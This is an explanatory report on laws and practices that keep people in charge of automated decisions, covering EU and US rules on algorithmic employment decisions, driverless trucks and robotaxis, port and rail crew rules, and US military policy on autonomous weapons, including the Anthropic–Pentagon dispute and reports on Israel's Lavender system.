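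| Law | Decisions covered | Trigger | What the human must be able to do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated, including scores on which a lender "draws strongly" | Intervene and consider the person's objections | Regulators and individuals |
| UK act of 2025 | Much the same | No meaningful human involvement | Intervene and consider the person's objections | Regulator and individuals |
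| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, override and stop the system | Regulators |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions in five areas | System replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Evaluate the output and other information, change the decision | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Primary reliance (sole reliance is illegal) | Corroborate or reject the output | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
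| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions in seven areas | Material influence, then a request after an adverse outcome | Consider primary evidence and override the decision | Attorney general |

Of the two newest US laws, Colorado's covers far more decisions, but it lets a company refuse a human review that would cost too much. SB 947 requires a review even if no one requests it and regardless of cost, but only for dismissals and discipline in which the employer relied primarily on software.

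### Penalties and the power to sue

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 22. People can also sue for compensation. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is generally €15 million or 3% of turnover. Anyone can complain to a regulator under the AI Act, but the act itself gives no right to damages.

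SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check of a dismissal takes a manager two hours and costs $120. Under the cost condition set out earlier, an employer that cares only about the penalty will skip the check unless it expects the state to catch at least 24% of such violations. The deterrent could be stronger than this, because a single dismissal might involve more than one violation and prosecutors can seek punitive damages and legal fees.

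Employees may be able to recover penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. A worker-side article in the National Law Review treats this route as available, while the employers' article warns only that employees may try to use it. The worker-side article objects that neither route compensates people for lost wages or distress. Even if Elena proved that the warehouse had broken the law, she could be worse off than before it dismissed her.

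Unions can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. Unions can therefore use the waiver in bargaining, much as the Pacific longshoremen traded their work rules for income guarantees. Employees without a union get the statutory minimum.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new act, and he can seek up to $20,000 per violation under the state's general consumer protection law. Before suing, he must give the company 60 days to correct the violation, unless it cannot be corrected or was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, which is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing across a state.

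### Delays and federal challenges

Several of these duties have been postponed or cut back before taking effect. The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. An amending regulation moved the main date to 2 December 2027 and the date for products to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, EU residents can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on the AI Act's oversight duties.

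Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect. The 2024 version would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The new law drops all three requirements, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

The replacement also faces a lawsuit. In December 2025, the president ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force on AI litigation. The following April, the department joined a case that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's original law. The court then approved an agreement that restricts enforcement of both the original law and its replacement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to request an injunction.

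According to Legal 500, the attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. If the court ruled in April 2027, he could not penalise a company for refusing a review that January, even though the law was already in force and no other official can enforce it.

The Federal Trade Commission also argued, in a proposed policy statement, that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI output may conflict with federal consumer law. It had not finalized the statement by mid-October 2026.

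### Objections from both sides

Supporters of SB 947 argue that employers adopted these tools before workers had any protection from them. In a California Senate press release, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". The worker-side article reports that about four in ten US workers get their schedules or assignments from automated systems. That figure does not measure how often software decides who loses a job, but it suggests that many employers already have the data they would need to automate such decisions.

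These laws can help even if the reviewer misses many errors. Elena's notice would tell her that software had scored her and whom to contact, and she might then explain the broken scanner. The notice and the right to respond contribute as much to this benefit as the reviewer's judgment does. But she benefits only if the employer admits that it relied primarily on the software.

Business groups object most to the amount of work that reviews would create. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that giving people review rights over routine matters would leave staff less time for those with serious complaints. This is plausible, but it is a better reason to cover fewer decisions than to review the serious ones less carefully, and Colorado's act already excludes many routine decisions.

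The US Chamber of Commerce focused on the timetable and the lack of a cost estimate. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this would not bind future enforcement. Companies have reason to complain about a deadline only six weeks after the state adopted its rules, though the court order gives them some relief.

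Worker advocates mostly object that the laws are too weak. The worker-side article compares SB 947 with a federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, which would let people sue for their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. According to the article, the federal bill is unlikely to advance. A legislature could answer part of both sides' complaints by covering fewer decisions and requiring proper compensation when an employer breaks the rules. Employers would then have fewer files to review and a stronger reason to review them well. California narrowed its bill but also removed workers' right to sue.

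## Robots and rules that require a person on site

A manager in another city can approve a dismissal, but some rules require a person to be in a truck cab, on a dock or aboard a train. Machines that can replace that person are regularly used in far fewer places than the software that scores warehouse staff.

### Robots in regular use

Driverless taxis have the best public record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added almost 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

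Waymo has to report its California trips to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses this data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had roughly 80% fewer crashes causing injury. The sample was too small to show an effect on deaths, because US roads have only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. Cars with a good average safety record can also still have a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

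Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Texas law did not require the observer, and Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety. Its competitor Kodiak started with an oilfield company in West Texas, largely on private roads.

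Machines do best where their owner controls the site. The mining company Rio Tinto runs crewless iron ore trains in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Container terminals in Rotterdam, Shanghai and Long Beach use driverless vehicles and automated cranes in their yards, though people still fasten and release the containers on the ships. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, and most repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place.

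Humanoid robots are meant to do more varied work, but the evidence on their performance comes mainly from their makers. Figure, a US start-up, said its robots spent about 1,250 hours in 2025 on one task at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. Elon Musk had predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in its factories by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he said they were not yet doing a material amount of work there.

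### Why physical work changes more slowly

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release. A software company can upgrade every customer's program on the same day, but a haulage company has to buy trucks, arrange servicing and wait for the old trucks to wear out.

A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a language model's. A language model that fails one time in 20 can still save an office worker time, because she can discard a bad draft and ask for another, but a self-driving truck that misjudges one junction in 20 is too dangerous to use. Developers therefore have to make the truck handle rare situations before they can remove the driver, and they need millions of miles of driving to encounter enough of them.

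Drivers also do small jobs that descriptions of their work leave out. A Waymo car cannot leave if a passenger has left a door open, and in early 2026 the company was paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to go and close the doors. A truck driver who breaks down on a US highway has to get out and place warning triangles on the road. The federal rule requiring this is meant to make a stopped truck visible, but it assumes there is a driver, so it became an obstacle to driverless trucks. Regulators refused in December 2024 to let driverless trucks use flashing lights on the cab instead, but gave Aurora a temporary waiver the following October.

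### A driver in the vehicle

US states decide whether a vehicle needs a driver, and their rules differ. At least 26 have accepted autonomous vehicles under less prescriptive rules than California's, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* New York still requires a licensed person at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The Teamsters, the union that represents many US drivers, backed the proposal.

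Boston could lose engineering work to a city with looser rules, though not the taxi rides themselves, and its residents may go without a cheaper or safer ride. If Waymo's injury figures hold in Boston's snow and narrow streets, requiring a driver would need a justification other than preventing accidents, such as protecting jobs.

California allowed driverless cars but banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The Teamsters wanted the legislature to require a human driver in heavy trucks. It passed a bill to do so in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Department of Motor Vehicles then wrote its own rules and lifted the ban in April 2026. The rules exclude hazardous and oversized loads and some bulk liquids, according to Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026).

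The new rules make the driver a temporary requirement instead of a permanent one. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to carry freight commercially. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* puts each phase at 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 50,000 for light vehicles. Ten heavy trucks each driving 500 miles a day would complete a phase in 100 days.

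Five hundred thousand miles is too short a distance to compare injury rates. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly one injury crash per three million miles, so an autonomous truck that was twice as dangerous would still have about a 70% chance of covering that distance without one. The DMV can learn more from hard braking and system failures, which are much more frequent and must be reported by companies. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, objects that autonomous trucks have not been shown to operate safely at scale, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The good results for robotaxis don't answer this objection, because a loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car and takes much longer to stop.

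The rules also give police someone to hold responsible for traffic violations, as a driver would be, without requiring a person in the vehicle. Police in San Bruno once stopped an autonomous car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because state law had no way to cite a vehicle without a driver. Officers can now send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has to tell the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the violation endangered others.

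The Teamsters sued California in early August 2026, seeking repeal of its self-driving truck rules (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Days later, the DMV issued its first heavy-truck test permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). California's new governor, elected in November, could revisit the rules. However, officials had worked on autonomous vehicle rules since about 2014, and FreightWaves thinks a quick reversal would be difficult.

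Many Californian companies bypassed the old ban for development work by testing their trucks in Texas. But a load bound for Los Angeles still needed a driver for the Californian part of the journey, so the ban protected driving jobs on the state's roads while it lasted.

### Cranes on the East and Gulf Coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to check in trucks without union labour. Its members went on strike for three days that October, mostly over pay and automation. Their new contract, which they ratified in February 2025, runs until September 2030 and raises wages by about 62%.

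The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes if they agree with the union on staffing, and press accounts describe a guarantee of one additional union job for each crane. The union objects to the cranes that stack containers at some terminals because they do most of each move on their own. A person controls only the last few feet, as the container comes down onto a truck, and can do this from an office for several cranes in turn. Requiring one worker for each crane would remove much of the labor savings.

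The union argued mainly for jobs, but also said that automated equipment made ports vulnerable to hackers. It lacked strong evidence that a person at each crane prevents accidents. Keeping people away from moving machines could reduce injuries, but terminals publish too little comparable data to settle this. The contract is best understood as what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" requirement, which keeps a person in a role to preserve jobs, and by that measure it has worked so far. The Pacific longshoremen accepted machines in return for payment in 1960, whereas the ILA used its bargaining power to limit them.

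Two studies support the union's claim that ports can do without automation. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automated terminals had 15% to 35% lower operating costs but also 7% to 15% lower productivity. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

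Both findings depend on how productivity is defined. Suppose a conventional crane team of 20 moves 30 containers an hour, and an automated system with eight people moves 27. The automated system serves the ship 10% more slowly, but each worker moves more than twice as many containers. Studies that find automation slower at the quay can therefore be right even if the employer saves money on labour.

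The comparisons also have weaknesses. McKinsey relied partly on an industry survey, and many of the terminals were early adopters still fixing faults. Companies automate where wages are high or land is scarce, so their terminals would differ from others even without automation. Shanghai's Yangshan port, which has a large automated terminal as well as conventional ones, has since come first in a World Bank ranking of how quickly ports handle ships, but its speed can't be attributed to automation alone. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that a port must automate to be fast, but it doesn't show that automation makes ports slow.

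Importers sent some cargo through Pacific ports in 2024 because the strike threatened to close the ports they normally used. Saving a few crane operators' wages is a much weaker reason to send a container bound for Atlanta through Los Angeles and then a long way by rail. The West Coast union has accepted automation since 2008, and several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have adopted it. If the ILA's limits on automation lead companies to avoid its ports, they will probably do so first when choosing where to build their next terminals. The 2025 contract is too recent to show whether this is happening.

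### Two people on a freight train

In the 1960s, when the railroads were still arguing over whether diesel locomotives needed firemen, US freight trains had crews of about five. By the 1990s they had about two. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, made two people the default minimum crew.

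The unions had wanted such a rule for years. Their case became more urgent in July 2013, when a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 for lack of evidence, and made a new proposal after a court struck down the withdrawal. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the new proposal. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* also links the rule to the chemical fire after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, though that train had three people aboard.

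Railroads challenged the rule in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit and lost 2–1 in August 2026 (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*). The dissenting judge interpreted the evidence very differently from the majority.

| FRA's evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic | Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed |
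| A 2013 oil train collision in North Dakota, where crew members limited the fire | The trains had crews of two and three, so this shows what extra people can do after an accident, not that they prevent one |
| Accidents due to human error rose by over 40%, as a rate, from 2013 to 2022 | The FRA did not link them to crew size |
| Research on teamwork, fatigue and attention | None of the reports measured whether one-person crews have more accidents |
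| Accounts of lives saved | They do not show how often this happens |

The third row is weaker still because the largest railroads all ran their main lines with at least two people, so most of the increase in human error must have happened under the staffing that the rule preserves.

Some of the conductor's contribution is nevertheless easy to understand. One former engineer said that when the train's horn and bell failed to get the attention of a small child on the track, his conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and waved the child away. A second person can also set hand brakes, or separate the cars of a stopped train to let an ambulance through a crossing. Positive Train Control, which automatically stops trains before certain collisions and derailments, does none of this. The FRA listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform.

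The court held that the FRA could act on such evidence without statistics. Major accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them to compare crew sizes would defeat the purpose of a precaution. This is a reasonable legal standard, but it leaves the size of the benefit unknown. The National Taxpayers Union points out in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely, but this evidence is also limited, because a few small railroads without a disaster cannot show that a three-mile train with a one-person crew would be equally safe.

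The FRA estimated the rule's cost at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for exemption paperwork. It did not count the second crew member's wages, since the large railroads were already paying them. The dissenting judge thought the omission unreasonable, because the rule prevents those railroads from saving the money later. As with the 1937 agreement on firemen, a rule that costs almost nothing at first can become expensive as technology improves.

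Unlike that agreement, the 2024 rule allows exceptions. Small railroads that notify the FRA and meet safety conditions can keep one-person operations they had already run for two years, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials. A large railroad has to submit a risk assessment and persuade the FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer". The rule also exempts trains driven by a remote control operator, a worker on the ground who controls the locomotive with a device worn on a belt. This arrangement is common in rail yards.

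The rule was in force in autumn 2026, though railroad groups had asked the full court to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reports in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*. The Trump administration defended the rule, which the previous administration had written. The engineers' union, BLET, now wants Congress to put the rule into law and to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. The union distinguishes between protecting the number of crew members and protecting the people qualified to do the work.

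Large railroads can't move their tracks to escape the rule, so avoiding it would mean customers shipping their freight by truck instead. Wilner (2021), in *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size*, notes that railroads have come to depend on containers, which customers can easily switch to the road. Whether a second crew member makes them switch depends on how many containers her wages are spread across and on whether trucks keep their drivers.

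### One supervisor for several vehicles

Remote supervisors work from an office and help vehicles that can't proceed by themselves. California distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer, and remote assistants, who give the vehicle advice or information. A remote driver can control only one vehicle at a time, so remote driving saves labour only if each vehicle rarely needs it.

If a worker costs $30 an hour, staffing costs $30 per vehicle-hour with one person per vehicle and $3 with one person for ten vehicles. Most of the possible saving comes from going from one vehicle per person to ten, since going from ten to 40 saves only another $2.25. The risk that two vehicles will need help at once keeps growing as each person supervises more of them.

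Suppose each vehicle requests help at random times, on average once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes to handle. The table shows how often the supervisor would already be busy when a request arrived.

| Vehicles per supervisor | Cost per vehicle-hour | Chance that she is already busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 0% |
| 5 | $6.00 | 2% |
| 10 | $3.00 | 4% |
| 20 | $1.50 | 9% |
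| 40 | $0.75 | 19% |

A company can greatly reduce the risk that no supervisor is free to handle a request by having supervisors share responsibility for a group of vehicles. If four people together cover 40 vehicles, the cost is still $3 per vehicle-hour, but all four are busy for fewer than one request in 10,000. Large fleets therefore have an advantage over small ones, which a regulator who looked only at the ratio of vehicles to people would miss.

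The calculation fails when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops, but some sent requests for a person to confirm, and the company said so many requests arrived together that the delays contributed to congestion. With 40 vehicles and four supervisors, 40 simultaneous requests of three minutes each would leave the last vehicles waiting 27 minutes. California now requires a communication link through which emergency workers can get an answer within 30 seconds. Companies can meet such a limit during a widespread disruption only if they have enough staff for the surge in requests or build vehicles that need less help.

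A vehicle that can wait safely also needs a different kind of supervision from one that can't. A taxi that stops at a dark junction is a nuisance and sometimes blocks an ambulance. A truck that loses its sensors at 65 miles an hour has to reach the shoulder by itself, because a supervisor who has been helping another vehicle can't understand the scene in time to prevent a crash. The supervisor can help only after the emergency.

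Waymo already has far more than ten vehicles per remote assistant. It told a US senator in a February 2026 letter that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Around half of them worked in the Philippines. When a job no longer has to be done on site, a company can move it to a country with lower wages. A rule requiring a driver in the seat prevents this.

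Regulators have begun to set qualifications for people who operate or supervise vehicles remotely. California's rules cover the licensing and training of remote staff. Transport Canada (2026) is adding remote control locomotive operators to the railway jobs it treats as critical for safety, effective in mid-2028 if the change proceeds as scheduled. Certification can keep supervisors competent, but it does little to preserve jobs. A fleet with 400 trucks on the road needs 400 drivers, or 40 remote supervisors if each oversees ten trucks.

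Remote supervision would also change the competition between trucks and trains. At the same $30 an hour, a two-person crew costs 30 cents per container-hour on a train with 200 containers, compared with $30 for a truck with its own driver. If one remote supervisor oversaw ten trucks, the labor cost would fall to $3 per truck, still ten times as much as on the long train. But on a short train with 20 containers, the two-person crew also costs $3 per container-hour, and removing one of them would halve that. The crew rule is therefore a small burden on the longest trains, where the FRA was most worried about safety, and a much larger one on the short trains that driverless trucks are most likely to replace.

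## Military rules on human control of force

If competition pushes institutions to give up human decisions, armed forces should feel that pressure more than most. When a US railroad has to keep two people on its freight trains, its US rivals face the same rule, but no regulator can make an enemy keep people in its decisions. Delay can also do more harm in war, since a force that waits too long for approval can lose a ship, while a business might lose a customer.

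### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a 2012 policy. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. The Washington think tank CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in it. The 2023 version kept the same approach. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according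 to Breaking Defense.

A commander can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. She might decide that a valley contains only enemy tanks, then launch a weapon that finds and attacks tanks there by itself. The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment, and whether this one qualifies depends on the circumstances. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the term vague for that reason, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts. But the vagueness also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that someone has broken the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

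Its other requirements are more specific. The military must test weapons realistically and give operators controls they can understand. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from an operator. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it.

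Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that, as of March 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the review. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons, or developers may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions.

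The boundary between exempt and non-exempt weapons can also be unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a target a person selected.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that aren't weapons, which may leave out software that only recommends targets.

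### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg News disclosed in June after reviewing the document. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

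These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and don't order anyone to remove people. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the reply doesn't contradict the doctrine. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. It also depends on what counts as AI, since US warships have for decades carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them automatically.

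### An overdue directive and a Senate bill

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", AP reported. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

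The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to prepare for more autonomous forces. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he expects to exist in about a year (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

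Congress may write its own rule on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and define it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses.

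The committee's version would be harder to weaken than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite, because only Congress can change a statute. It still would not require a person to approve each attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee had approved the draft, but both chambers still had to pass it before it could become law.

Either rule needs people to apply it. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The Pentagon already lacks staff to support its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division that teaches the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its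 ten posts by February. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

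### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep people in control of weapons through a contract. It had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Anthropic's court filing, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

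Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit such weapons, the contract would have been stricter than the government's own policy. Someone could agree with Amodei about the weapons but still doubt that a supplier should set the limit for an elected government.

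In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and in August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. The judge found that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns sabotage by adversaries, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements.

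A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the second statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

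Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can bypass its restrictions by buying from companies that don't ask for such terms, because a supplier's restriction binds a customer only as long as the customer needs that supplier.

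### Attacks that leave no time for approval

The strongest argument for removing the human step is that some attacks are over before anyone could approve a response. How much time a defender has depends on how far away it detects the threat, how close it can let the threat come before firing, and how fast the threat is moving:

time to decide = (detection distance − latest firing distance) / speed

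Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away, and the ship must fire before the missile is within 10 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. The following table uses invented distances and speeds and assumes that one officer approves every shot.

| Threat | Detected at | Must fire by | Speed | Time to decide | Time for each of 20 arriving together |
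|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 10 km | 2 km | 50 m/s | 160 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 25 km | 10 km | 300 m/s | 50 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 25 km | 10 km | 900 m/s | 17 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

An officer could approve a shot at one subsonic missile, but she could not judge 20 separately. If she had to approve every shot, some of the missiles would hit the ship. Even slow drones pose this problem in large numbers.

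Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. The important human decision then comes earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic fire, in which direction and against which targets. For example, the commander can leave it off near a civilian air route.

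The exemption covers only weapons aimed at objects such as missiles, so a mistake usually does less harm than it would if the weapon targeted people. But a mistake can still kill people if the weapon hits a crewed aircraft. In 2003 US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

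People make fatal mistakes under the same pressure. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. These cases suggest that an approval given within a minute or two, by someone who expects an attack, is a weak safeguard. They can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes in air defence.

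Military leaders can also treat delay as a danger. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is meant to get the equipment to troops faster and doesn't change the rules for using it.

### Twenty seconds for a planned strike

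Speed is much harder to justify when an army plans a strike hours or days ahead. Yet the best-known reports of very short approval times concern people an army had chosen as targets in advance.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, officers knew the software was wrong in roughly 10% of cases but often checked little more than whether the target was a man, which would catch a mistake only if the software had picked a woman.

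The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and its own directives. This describes what analysts are required to do, whereas the officers described what they said happened. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either version. If the officers were right, life-and-death decisions received only nominal review, as decisions did in the civilian agencies described earlier.

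Lack of time does not explain why the reviews were so short. The outlets reported that officers first approved a man's name, and that other software later tracked when he entered his home. Officers could have spent an hour on the approval without letting him escape.

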